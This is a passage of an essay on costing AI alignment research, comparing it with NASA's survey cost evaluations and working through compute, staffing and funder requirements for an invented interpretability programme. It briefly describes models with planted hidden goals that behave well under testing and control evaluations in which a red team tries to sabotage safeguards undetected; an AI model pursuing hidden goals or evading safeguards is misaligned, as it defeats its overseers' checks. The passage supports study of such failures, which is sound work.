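The 2011 planetary survey did something similar for medium-sized missions. The committee only needed to know whether each could fit under a limit of about $1 billion. If an estimate came out at $1.3 billion, the committee assumed a clever lead scientist could trim the mission to fit. Persinger says that for the Earth science survey evaluated in 2017, Aerospace fully assessed three concepts and gave "binning estimates" for another 20 to 30, most of which had no real design.

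David Bearden of Aerospace told the workshop that costs at the survey stage are uncertain by about 50 percent in either direction. A $1 billion estimate would mean $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion. A committee could not safely rank such a mission against one estimated at $1.3 billion, but it could tell both apart from a $5 billion mission. Roman and SMAP went beyond even that range, with both costing more than twice their early estimates after NASA changed the designs.

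### A quick first pass

Jay Bookbinder, who had led the team proposing the X-ray observatory IXO, suggested a cheap way to estimate rough costs early, which he called a "sniff test". A survey would first publish its scientific goals, and teams would propose missions to meet them. Estimators would quickly cost each mission to one significant figure and tell the team, which could then, for instance, drop an instrument. The committee would then rank the missions still under consideration and send only the best for a full evaluation.

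Bookbinder thought this would have helped IXO. His team had designed it before the survey began, to meet a long list of scientific requirements. When the survey's report came out, he saw that a far simpler and cheaper observatory would have met the committee's goals. For the next survey he entered, on solar physics, he submitted three versions of one mission, priced from $450 million to $850 million.

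Bearden supported both ideas. He wanted evaluators to examine two to four versions of each mission, from the cheapest one worth flying to the most ambitious one the budget allowed. He also thought committees focused too much on the 70th-percentile figure and too little on the spread of possible costs around it.

A first pass could eliminate a good idea, since an estimate that rough can easily be wrong by half. Teams that learn they are over the limit also have a reason to make their plans look cheaper than they are. The full evaluation should catch understated costs in the missions that reach it, but nobody would recheck the missions already eliminated.

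### Criticisms and replies

Others at the workshop had more basic objections. One audience member said the evaluations produced the wrong costs for the wrong missions, because NASA often flies a smaller version of what a survey recommends, as it did with the Spitzer and Chandra telescopes. A smaller version that did 90 percent of the science for half the money would offer 1.8 times as much science per dollar, but the committee would not have ranked it.

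Scott Hubbard, from the planetary survey, replied that the cheaper Europa and Mars missions NASA later found still served the survey's goals. This seems to concede part of the point, since NASA found them only after the committee had made its ranking. Steven Battel thought the evaluations mostly distorted the timetable, because they took so long that committees had to choose missions earlier than they would have liked.

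Another participant saw signs that some solar physicists had enlarged cheap missions to qualify for an evaluation and get more attention. Bearden answered that the procedure adds little below a certain cost. That is a good reason to have a threshold, but teams may still be tempted to enlarge missions to reach it.

Bookbinder also wanted teams and estimators to reconcile their figures whenever these differed widely, but the Academies' confidentiality rules prevented this. Bearden said Aerospace had worked openly with the Europa team after the survey without losing its independence. According to Persinger, the Academies were reconsidering the rule against contact by 2019.

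Project teams often complain that the evaluations are too pessimistic. Persinger replied that results so far do not show this. He worked for Aerospace and gave no figures, but Roman's history fits his claim. In fields that change quickly, though, estimates could also become too high. The National Academies warned in 2017 that cost models rely on past hardware and lag behind new methods, so they may miss the savings from building satellites in large numbers.

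Friedl and Bearden disagreed about whether an accurate estimate would have helped. NASA cancelled one mission from the 2007 survey after its cost grew to nearly $1 billion. A team later proposed a $150 million spacecraft to do the same science with basically the same kind of instrument. Bearden thought an independent evaluation would have led the committee to set a firm limit. Friedl said an evaluation would not have made "a scrap of difference" unless the committee had written that limit into its report. The planetary committee's treatment of the Mars rover supports Friedl, because its report contained both a cost limit and instructions for enforcing it.

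The hardest question was about missions with few precedents, such as swarms of small satellites. Bearden said that Aerospace used the few examples it had, including communications satellites, and assumed that later copies typically cost half as much as the first. He admitted that Aerospace did not yet fully understand the costs and risks. Battel pointed out that scientists may be unable to build enough copies of an instrument for a swarm, however much money they have, and that a cost estimate can miss this limit. Instrument builders had recently been unable to keep up with simultaneous orders for several spacecraft.

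### Costing 500 experiments

The survey of biological and physical sciences in space, published in 2023, is the closest precedent for alignment, because its committee wanted prices for programmes of research and not just for spacecraft. It called these programmes research campaigns. One of them aimed to develop life-support systems that use living things to grow food, clean water and renew air on long space missions. The National Academies' *Thriving in Space* (2023) describes how the survey turned that aim into something Aerospace could price:

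1. The survey's scientists divided the problem into four lines of research and linked them to the survey's main scientific questions.
2. They planned five groups of experiments, arranged so that later ones would build on earlier ones. This came to about 500 experiments and a similar number of environmental samples.
3. For each experiment they noted the type and the equipment it needed, such as a plant growth chamber or a bioreactor. From this they could calculate how much of the astronauts' time it would take and how much mass would have to go up and come back.
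4. An engineering panel worked with Aerospace to add everything else the campaign needed, including laboratories on the ground, matching control experiments on Earth, new technology and management.

Aerospace then estimated the costs by comparison with past work, mostly on the International Space Station (ISS). Some of the experiments would take place on commercial stations that did not exist yet, so the team adjusted the companies' published plans based on experience with the ISS. Finally, it ran a simulation to decide how much to hold in reserve. The reserve for equipment still in development was a sum of money, while the reserve for the period of experiments was funding to continue for longer than planned.

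The method works because a new research question can still involve familiar tasks. NASA has long experience running experiments on the station, even if it doesn't know which plants will keep a crew alive on the way to Mars. But the price depends on how many experiments are needed, and the figure of 500 was the scientists' judgement. If they need 800, the costs that depend on the number of experiments will rise by 60 percent, even if Aerospace has every unit cost right.

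The estimates included an allowance for campaigns that grow, but there were no finished campaigns of this kind to base it on. It is too early to know whether the allowance was large enough. It would matter even more for an alignment agenda, where the first few experiments may change the researchers' plans.

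## What must an alignment agenda state before anyone can cost it?

The James Webb Space Telescope project went far over budget but still produced a working telescope. Once engineers have finished an observatory and launched it safely, it will almost certainly work. But an alignment team can complete every experiment it planned and learn only that its idea fails. Its funder has then paid for a result that may be valuable but doesn't solve the problem.

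An assessor can estimate the cost of finding out whether one idea works, but the cost of solving alignment also depends on how many ideas fail first. Suppose each serious attempt costs $10 million. If one attempt in five succeeds, funders will spend an average of $50 million to get the first success. If one in a hundred succeeds, the average rises to $1 billion. An assessor with good data on salaries and computing prices might get the $10 million roughly right, but nobody knows the success rate. Aerospace likewise priced the experiments in the 2023 space research campaigns without pricing the discoveries they might lead to.

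Answering a research question can also cost less than the full programme. If a $1 million pilot shows that an idea fails, the funder can keep the $5 million set aside for the main study. An assessor should therefore give both the total cost and the cost of reaching each point where the work might stop.

### If alignment can't be solved

Some researchers think no amount of money would solve alignment. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives three reasons.

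First, alignment has no fixed target. People's values differ, conflict and change, and AI systems may help to change them. Judging a system by its eventual effects doesn't solve this, because nobody knows how long to wait. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. By the standards of the time, it would have done what its users wanted. If transformers later caused great harm, people could call the same system misaligned.

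His second reason is that, even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee in general that a system will meet it. He cites proofs that checking simple properties of some neural networks can take impractically long in the worst case, and that for sufficiently general systems no procedure always gives the right answer. He also cites work showing that a finite number of tests can't certify a system's behaviour on an unlimited range of inputs.

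Finally, Großmann argues that aligned systems can still cause harm together. In one experiment he describes, researchers compared single models with groups organised to work together, all trained to follow the same ethical principles. The groups did better on business goals but worse on the ethical criteria. He admits that neither this experiment nor similar ones established that the individual models were perfectly aligned.

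If Großmann is right, the total cost of solving alignment is meaningless because nothing would mark the end of the work. This is a good reason to distrust any estimate of that total. It is still possible to estimate the cost of answering a narrower question, such as whether a certain tool can detect a certain fault in 60 particular models. Drug companies similarly budget for clinical trials even though medicine has no end point.

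Großmann accepts that researchers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and he thinks alignment research is useful for learning how models fail. His mathematical results are mostly about the worst case. Similar results apply to ordinary software, but engineers still check particular programs for particular faults.

Part of his argument even supports careful costing. He wants people to judge alignment against a target fixed in advance, because otherwise they can call almost any bad outcome unintended. Researchers have the same freedom if they decide after seeing the results what they were testing.

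His argument about rare failures is more troublesome, because testing for them can be extremely expensive. Even a tiny failure rate matters in a system that people use millions of times. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million, a team needs about three million independent trials without a single failure. That costs $30,000 at one cent per trial and $30 million at $10 per trial. The trials must also resemble real use, which is hard to arrange for uses that don't exist yet.

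An assessor should refuse to cost an agenda that promises safe behaviour in every situation, and ask for a narrower claim. Supporters of an approach called Guaranteed Safe AI, for example, want guarantees relative to a stated safety rule and model of the world. An assessor could try to cost such a guarantee for one system, although Großmann doubts that anyone can model an open and changing world accurately enough. A funder should expect to pay to repeat some tests as models change.

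### Six things to state

An assessor needs an alignment team to state six things:

1. The problem. The team says which failure of AI systems it wants to prevent or detect. This lets the assessor leave out work that has nothing to do with it.
2. The claim to be tested. "We will study deception in language models" could use up any budget. "This method detects deception more often than reading the model's answers does" could turn out to be false, so the team can finish testing it.
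3. The experiments. The team gives their number and type, and says what it will compare its method with. The assessor can then multiply quantities by prices.
4. The models and access required. A small model that anyone can download costs far less to work with than a leading company's newest one. Some experiments also require access to a model's internal numbers, which the company may refuse at any price.
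5. The decision points. These are dates or results, fixed in advance, at which the funder continues, changes or stops the programme.
6. The result that would count as failure. Without one, a team can respond to every disappointing result by asking for a larger model or another year, and the cost has no upper limit.

Telescope teams already give Aerospace rough equivalents of most of these, such as science goals and required performance, but they don't have to say what observation would show that the telescope was a bad idea.

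The failure result needs particular care, because an experiment can fail without providing much evidence against the idea behind it. A detection method might fail because the idea is wrong, or because the team trained it on too few examples. A good statement specifies how much effort a fair test would take, which is also the amount the assessor has to cost.

### How two research calls compare

Funders already ask for some of this information. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, which opened its first round of applications in July 2025. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers can also get computing resources from Amazon Web Services. Projects should generally last 6 to 24 months, though *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) gives 4 to 6 months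 for those that AISI funds directly.

The other call came from the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) describes a plan to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months. Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million, and projects would last six months to two years. A companion guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), describes what the foundation wanted in each of 21 research areas.

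| What an assessor needs | AISI | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A problem statement of up to 500 words | A choice of 21 areas, most with detailed reasons for funding them |
| Claim to be tested | Objectives and expected outcomes | Specific in some areas, such as beating an existing method |
| Experiments | A methodology | Detailed rules in several areas |
| Models and access | Infrastructure needs, including compute | Compute needs in some areas, and the type of model access in others |
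| Decision points | Milestones, linked to monthly payments | No general rule, but short planning grants for the most speculative work |
| Result that counts as failure | Not requested | Often implied by the rules of the test |

AISI's requirements are mostly about delivery. Applicants have to show that they can do the work within the time and budget and have considered the risks. But a milestone is not necessarily a point at which the funder decides whether to continue. A team can reach one by finishing an experiment, even if the result is a good reason to stop.

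At the end of a project, AISI checks whether the team achieved all the agreed outcomes. A team that promised a working method and found that it didn't work might seem to have missed its target, but if it had promised a fair test of the method, it would have done what it agreed to do. An assessor should prefer the promise of a test because its cost is more predictable.

Open Philanthropy comes closer to asking for the cost of an answer. For work on new model designs that are easier to understand, applicants must estimate the computing power needed "to learn whether their proposed techniques work at all" and, separately, the amount needed to learn whether the techniques can compete with existing ones. The same rule applies to work on models that do more of their reasoning in readable text. With both estimates, a funder can pay for the first test before committing to the second.

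The rules also make failure easy to recognise in several areas. Researchers who want to use a model's internal computations for a practical task must compare their method with the best methods that don't use them. The guide mentions an attempt to reduce a model's bias by adjusting its internal features, which worked no better than writing a good prompt. Control evaluations test whether safeguards would hold if an AI system tried to sabotage its developers. One team plays the attacker, and the safeguards have failed if that team succeeds without being caught.

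Neither call was meant to produce the documents an outside assessor would need, and it would be unreasonable to demand them from every applicant. Open Philanthropy first asked for a 300-word summary, and AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* requires only a rough estimate at the first stage. AISI received more than 800 applications and invited 101 full ones, so about seven in eight applicants never had to prepare a detailed budget. Bookbinder wanted a similar quick first pass for space missions. A statement of all six items makes more sense for the few agendas that ask for several million dollars.

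### Theoretical agendas

Theoretical work is cheap to fund, but the cost of reaching a result is hard to estimate. A funder can easily work out what four mathematicians will cost for two years, but two years is a spending limit, not an estimate of how long the proof will take. In Friedl's terms, an assessor can bound the cost of an attempt but can't price the result. If the money runs out before the mathematicians find a proof, the claim may still be true.

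The two funders treat theory differently. AISI orders the questions in *Our priority research areas* roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, and invites researchers from many disciplines. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for conceptual work, including research on the nature of agency, and for entirely new approaches to aligning systems much more capable than people. It wrote that the conceptual work had an "intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". It also admitted that it might lack the expertise to recognise a good proposal, so a low rating could partly reflect its reviewers' limits.

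One of Open Philanthropy's favourite topics for theorists was estimating the probability of misbehaviour too rare to find by random sampling. This work is easier to cost because researchers can check their methods. They can choose an event that happens once in a million tries, run the model enough times to count how often it occurs, and compare the result with the estimate from a method that uses much less compute. If the estimate is badly wrong for events they can count, they have little reason to trust the method on rarer ones.

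A theorem can also be a clear answer without being a solution. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies a person and an AI system that exchange messages until they roughly agree on the value of a task's outcome. For one task, he proves that the number of messages needed grows no faster than

D + 1/(ε²δ²)

where D is the number of possible situations in the task, ε is the disagreement they will tolerate, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The trouble is D, which doubles with every yes-or-no fact that matters. Forty such facts give about a trillion situations. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, which rules out a general shortcut when the number of tasks or agents becomes extremely large.

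This looks like more support for Großmann, but the result depends on its assumptions. Nayebi notes that if both sides start with the same beliefs, an earlier theorem gives a number of messages that doesn't depend on D. He also describes conditions under which agreement becomes more feasible. The proof is most useful to a funder as a warning about which approaches won't scale.

Theorists can make an agenda easier to assess by dividing it into smaller questions. They might promise to settle a special case within a year, or to search for a counterexample before trying to prove the general claim. Open Philanthropy expected to consider planning grants of three or six months for its most speculative category, during which researchers could develop a full proposal and sometimes run a small pilot. An assessor could cost the planning period immediately and the remaining work once the proposal was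 ready.

### An invented programme

The rest of the assessment is easier to explain with an invented example. A programme's proponents want $10 million over three years to test whether interpretability tools, which read a model's internal computations, can find goals that researchers have planted in language models.

Each stage takes a year. In stage 1, the team builds the test models. In stage 2, it trains the tools and runs blind trials, in which the people using the tools don't know which models have a planted goal. In stage 3, it repeats the trials on a leading company's model.

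| What the assessor needs | What the proponents state |
|---|---|
| Problem | A model might pursue a goal its developers don't know about and behave well whenever they test it. |
| Claim to be tested | People with interpretability tools can identify a planted goal more often than people who can only talk to the model. |
| Experiments | The team builds 80 models, half of them with a planted goal. It uses 20 to train the tools and keeps 60, again half with a goal, for the blind trials. Two groups examine the same 60 models, one with the tools and one without. |
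| Models and access | Stages 1 and 2 use models that anyone can download. Stage 3 needs ten versions of the company's model, five with a planted goal, and access to their internal computations. |
| Decision points | After year 1, the work continues only if at least 36 of the 40 planted goals still affect behaviour after ordinary safety training. After year 2, it continues only if the tools pass the blind trials. |
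| Result that counts as failure | The group with the tools identifies fewer than 15 of the 30 planted goals in the blind trials, or no more than the other group does. |

To pass, the group with the tools must identify at least 21 of the 30 goals and at least six more than the other group. It must also report a goal in no more than three of the 30 models that have none. Any other result is inconclusive, and the funder must then decide whether to pay for more trials.

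Planting the goals gives the team a known right answer, which it wouldn't have with a goal that arose by accident. Open Philanthropy compares tests on deliberately corrupted models to a "challenge trial", in which doctors infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine. But planted goals may be easier to find than natural ones, so passing the test would be limited evidence that the team could find real hidden goals.

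The size of the trial also affects how clear the answer is. If the group finds 21 of the 30 goals, its true success rate on models like these could plausibly be from about 50 to 85 percent. Halving that range would take roughly four times as many models. An assessor should tell the funder about this trade-off, because the cheapest version of the programme is also the most likely to end in an unclear result.

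If the tools fail in year 2, the funder gets its answer without paying for stage 3. If they pass, stage 3 still depends on a company's cooperation, and ten versions of one model allow only a rough check.

The $10 million request is large compared with recent calls for proposals. It is twice Open Philanthropy's usual maximum, and the upper tier of Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offers $1 million to $5 million or more for projects of one to three years. A funder considering $10 million for a single programme could reasonably spend a small part of that sum on finding out whether the programme needs more.

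## How much compute would an agenda need, and can an outsider estimate it?

The proponents of the invented programme want $10 million, including $1 million for compute. An outsider can check the compute budget more easily than most of the request because it depends on a few quantities that the team has to choose anyway. OpenAI's *AI and compute* made a similar point about AI progress in general, arguing that compute is "unusually quantifiable" while new ideas and data are hard to track.

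### From tokens to dollars

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Two rules of thumb give the amount of arithmetic:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

running FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Running a model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Training adds about four more operations per parameter for each token, which are used to calculate how to change the parameters. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the estimator counts only those.

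Two more steps turn this into money:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (useful FLOP per second × 3,600)

cost = GPU-hours × rental price

The H100, an Nvidia chip that many researchers rent, can in theory do about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. It spends some of its time waiting for data, so a well-run training job might get 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second from it.

The cloud company Nebius raised its price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists prices from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour across providers.

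### Training the tools

The invented programme's team plans to use sparse autoencoders to study a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of 8,192 numbers, and the length of that list is called the model's width. A single number rarely means much to a person, because the model mixes many concepts together.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network designed to isolate the concepts. It converts the list into a much longer one, here a million numbers called features, and then rebuilds the original list from them. It is trained to rebuild the list accurately while leaving nearly all the features at zero. Researchers hope each feature will then correspond to something they can recognise, such as a programming language or a false statement.

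The team wants one autoencoder for each layer, trained on 8 billion tokens. An assessor can work out the bill as follows:

1. Each autoencoder needs 8,192 × 1,000,000 parameters to produce the features and the same number to rebuild the list. That makes about 16.4 billion.
2. Training one takes 6 × 16.4 billion × 8 billion, or about 7.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training all 80 takes about 6.3 × 10²².
3. The team must also run the 70-billion-parameter model over the text to obtain the lists. This takes 2 × 70 billion × 8 billion, or about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, which adds less than 2 percent.
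4. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, the total comes to about 44,000 GPU-hours.

At Nebius's price, that costs about $200,000. At the cheapest and most expensive prices on IntuitionLabs' list, it would cost about $66,000 and $310,000.

The 80 autoencoders together have about 1.3 trillion parameters, nearly 19 times as many as the model they describe. An assessor who knew only the model's size would therefore have little idea of the cost. The numbers of features and layers matter much more, and the team could reduce either. Training autoencoders for only eight layers would cost about $23,000, although the team might miss a goal that shows up more clearly in the other 72.

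### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts arithmetic, but the team also has to store the lists. At two bytes per number, eight billion tokens at 80 layers produce about 10.5 petabytes. If storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, keeping all of it costs $210,000 a month, which is more than the chips cost.

The team could avoid storing the lists by training all 80 autoencoders while the model runs. Each autoencoder would need about 260 gigabytes of memory during training. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so each would need at least four chips, and the team would have to rent at least 320 at once. The team could instead train one autoencoder at a time, but it would have to run the model again for each one, on average through half its layers. That would add about 31,000 GPU-hours, or $140,000.

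The formula can also overestimate the compute needed. Since nearly all the features are zero, carefully written software can skip most of the arithmetic involving them. In the best case this removes about five-sixths of the FLOP, though the chips usually run the rest less efficiently. An assessor should ask which software the team will use and how fast it ran in a short test.

Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models in 2024, provides a rough check. The company said the work took about 15 percent of the compute it had used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Google trained that model on 8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP for the model and about 6.5 × 10²² for Gemma Scope. The invented programme's tool training would use almost exactly as much compute as Gemma Scope, which is at least a realistic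 amount for a large interpretability project.

The check gives less reason to trust the formula's accuracy. The Gemma Scope autoencoders had hundreds of billions of parameters in total, and Google trained each on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Assuming 500 billion parameters in total and 8 billion tokens per autoencoder, the formula gives 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, a little over a third of the figure based on Google's statement. The parameter count is too vague to make this ratio precise, and trial runs may account for some of the difference. But if the invented programme's estimate were too low by the same factor, the tools would cost about $540,000 instead of $200,000.

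### What raises the bill

The first training run often goes wrong, or works badly enough that the team wants to try other settings, so the table allows for two full reruns. It also assumes that the team trains each of its 80 test models on 200 million tokens, and that the tool users study 100 million tokens from each of the 60 models in the blind trials.

| Item | GPU-hours | Cost at $4.50 an hour |
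|---|---|---|
| Building the 80 test models | 5,000 | $21,000 |
| One set of autoencoders | 44,000 | $200,000 |
| Two reruns | 89,000 | $400,000 |
| Running the models and tools in the blind trials | 6,000 | $27,000 |
| **Total** | **144,000** | **$648,000** |

This leaves about $350,000 of the $1 million, but the blind trials could use up much of it. If the investigators need a billion tokens from each model instead of 100 million, the trials will cost about $270,000, mostly for running the autoencoders. Conversations with the models may also cost more than the formula's estimate, because chips are much less efficient when they produce text one token at a time.

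A more serious problem is that the budget is only right if autoencoders trained on the original model also work on the 60 altered versions of it used in the trials. If they don't, and the team has to train a new set for every version, this will cost $12 million, more than the whole programme. Adjusting the existing set for each version might be enough. If each adjustment took 5 percent of the original training compute, the adjustments would cost $600,000 and bring the total to about $1.25 million.

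Aerospace would add this to the estimate as a threat. An outsider can easily estimate its cost but needs an interpretability researcher's help to judge how likely it is. The team could also find out by trying its autoencoders on two or three altered models before training the full set.

Stage 3 costs more because the company's model is probably larger. If it were twice as wide and had 120 layers, a set of autoencoders with the same number of features would cost three times as much, or $600,000. Training them for only every tenth layer would cost about $60,000. But companies often keep the size of their newest models secret, so an assessor may have to give a range until the company cooperates.

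The $1 million also excludes the cost of AI systems that help with the research, which could be large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of these systems a day at list prices.

### Will compute get cheaper?

Most of the tool training happens in the programme's second year, so the assessor needs a price for chips a year or more ahead. Chips normally get cheaper as they age, but a team that waited in 2026 would have paid more. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents had risen 35 percent since January, and rents for the newer H200 had risen 160 percent. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the increase to a surge in demand for Anthropic's Claude and for open models, and to AI companies that had raised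 money and wanted chips.

Teams that commit for longer pay less, but their prices rose too. The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis data that the cloud company Akash Network cites. At $2.35, the autoencoders would cost about $105,000. A one-year contract suits a team with steady work better than a team that needs hundreds of chips for a week.

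Other data show a smaller rise. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that 75 providers post. From October 2024 to November 2026, the median for a group that includes the H100, H200 and A100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. The median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06, and the median for the newest chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45. These figures don't necessarily contradict the others, since they start earlier. They also combine different chips, and the listings change from month to month. For a budget, a written quote for the chip the team plans to use is better than any of these averages.

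A newer chip may also cost somewhat less per FLOP. Nebius charges $8.50 an hour for a B200, nearly twice its H100 price, but at the same utilization the B200 does more than twice as much arithmetic.

The strongest evidence for falling costs is about the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks, which Gundlach and colleagues estimated in November 2025 had been falling five- to tenfold a year. Much of that fall came from developers getting the same performance with less computation. An alignment team that needs an AI system to grade answers or label features benefits, because it can switch to a cheaper system that does the job equally well. But the invented programme has to study a particular model with a particular number of features. Its cost will fall only if chips get cheaper or someone finds a better way to train autoencoders, so the assessor shouldn't apply a tenfold discount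 to it.

A further 35 percent rise in compute rental prices would add about $227,000 to the $648,000 total. The programme could afford that, but not if it also had to pay for adjusting the autoencoders for every model.

### Agendas that need more than money

Compute matters much more to some agendas than to others.

| Main constraint | Examples | What the assessor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Theory of goal-directed agents, experiments on very small models | Set a small allowance for compute and concentrate on salaries |
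| Compute | Autoencoders for large models, repeated training runs to test methods of scalable oversight | Apply the formulas, ask for a test run and price the reruns |
| Access to a company's models | Stage 3 of the invented programme, studies of how a leading model changes during training | Find out what the company has agreed to and price the delay if it is late |

Experiments on small models can be almost free. Training a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is less than an hour on one H100 and costs under $4. Finding out whether the results hold for a model hundreds of times larger may still require an expensive experiment at that scale.

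Access is harder to price because companies don't sell it by the hour. A customer can pay to send questions to a leading model, but can't see its internal computations or the saved copies from its training. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four organisations deeper access to assess its models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says this can include saved copies of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. One of the four, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse models during training, which is fairly close to what stage 3 requires.

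OpenAI chose the four organisations, so another team can't count on the same access whatever its budget. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms for Apollo Research, which will send six people for four months. OpenAI will supply the compute and may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for removals just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for secure on-site work, conflicts of interest and cool-off periods.

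thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. A similar gap between promise and contract could ruin stage 3. An assessor should treat a company's encouraging email as no access at all, and give separate prices for the first two stages and the third. If the company signs and supplies the chips, the compute for stage 3 may cost the funder nothing. If it signs six months late, the funder still has to pay the staff while they wait, as NASA does when a mission is delayed.

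### What companies spend on safety

Companies that develop leading models do some of the most compute-intensive alignment research. Their safety teams compete with other teams for chips, so an assessor needs to know how many GPU-hours the safety teams will actually get.

OpenAI's record shows why a promise of compute is not enough. In July 2023 it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on how to make AI safe when it is much more capable than people, and set up a team called Superalignment to do the work. Fortune (2024) reported, citing about six people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never provided the 20 percent and that its leaders repeatedly rejected the team's requests for chips. OpenAI had disbanded the team by then. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI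 has denied promising the compute to that team in particular and said the commitment was to safety research.

The pledge was also vague. According to Quartz, one of Fortune's sources said that OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. The pledge covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured, so safety's share of the total could shrink as the company added more. Under the 5 percent reading, OpenAI could have kept the pledge by giving safety 5 percent of the 2023 amount each year. If its total compute doubled annually, safety's share would then have dropped to 2.5 percent after one year and about 0.6 percent after three.

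Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that about 6 percent of the company's compute for AI research and development went to safety work in one week of July. For research and development done by AI systems, the share was about 12 percent. The safety category includes alignment, interpretability and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative, and that some safety research depends more on people than on chips.

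The 6 percent is a share of Anthropic's research compute, not of all its compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites company accounts showing that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Those uses include free users and internal work as well as research. If all of the 73 percent were research, safety would get about 4.4 percent of the total. If research were half of all compute, safety would get 3 percent.

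Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, so a share of 3 to 4.4 percent would be roughly $170 million to $240 million a quarter. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's call for proposals offered about $40 million in total. The estimate is rough because it applies one week's share to a different quarter's spending, and Gan points out that Anthropic labelled its workloads on a best-effort basis. But it suggests that a company could run the invented programme's experiments with a tiny part of its existing safety compute.

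A company can also spend heavily on safety without doing more research. In August 2026 OpenAI said its new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring may prevent serious incidents, but the chips it uses aren't available for testing alignment ideas. An assessor should therefore ask a company how many GPU-hours a particular agenda will receive, on which chips and in which months, and pay little attention to the overall percentage it spends on safety.

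### Would more compute make AI safer?

Gan considers who should give up compute if a company does more safety research. He imagines a company that puts 50 percent of its compute into making its models more capable, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Gan assumes this split, although Anthropic's figures make the 5 percent plausible.

In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the risk of losing control of AI from then on. Half of the learning needs no compute of its own, because the company also learns by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share:

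speed of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5 percent)

Doubling the share to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. With a constant share of almost 15 percent, taken entirely from customers, learning is 36 percent faster and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If the company does most of the extra safety research early, the probability falls to 51 percent, because the knowledge is useful for longer.

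Gan finds that the extra compute for safety should come from compute used to serve customers, if customers can use most of the chips that become free once the company finishes developing its models. Taking it from capability research would make customers wait longer for a large improvement in service. If customers couldn't use those chips, they would lose less by waiting, and some of the compute should come from capability research too. The answer also changes if capability research takes more than about 64 percent of compute at the start. Judging by its accounts, Anthropic may be above that level, but the accounts don't separate research from service to free users.

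None of these percentages comes from measuring what safety research achieves. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan also tries 25 percent. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. In the AI Futures Project's example, 40 percent is the risk if developers have to make a documented case that their systems are safe. Gan chose to treat it as the effect of a pause. Other assumptions would give quite different returns. For example, if three-quarters of safety learning needed no dedicated compute, doubling the safety share would speed up learning by about a tenth instead of a fifth.

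The model also treats safety research as a single activity, so a funder can't use it to choose between work on autoencoders and experiments on oversight. Gan says testing its predictions would require data on research compute, customer use, capability progress, and how much particular safety work reduces risk. A company could get the first two from its own records. The last concerns tractability, which can't be determined by counting GPU-hours.

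## How many researchers would an agenda need, and are there enough of them?

The invented programme needs 12 people for three years. At an assumed $250,000 a year each for pay, taxes, benefits and office space, they cost $9 million, nine times the compute budget. Staff and compute together use the whole $10 million, leaving no reserve if the team hires late, has to pay more than planned, or needs a thirteenth person.

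### What the twelve people do

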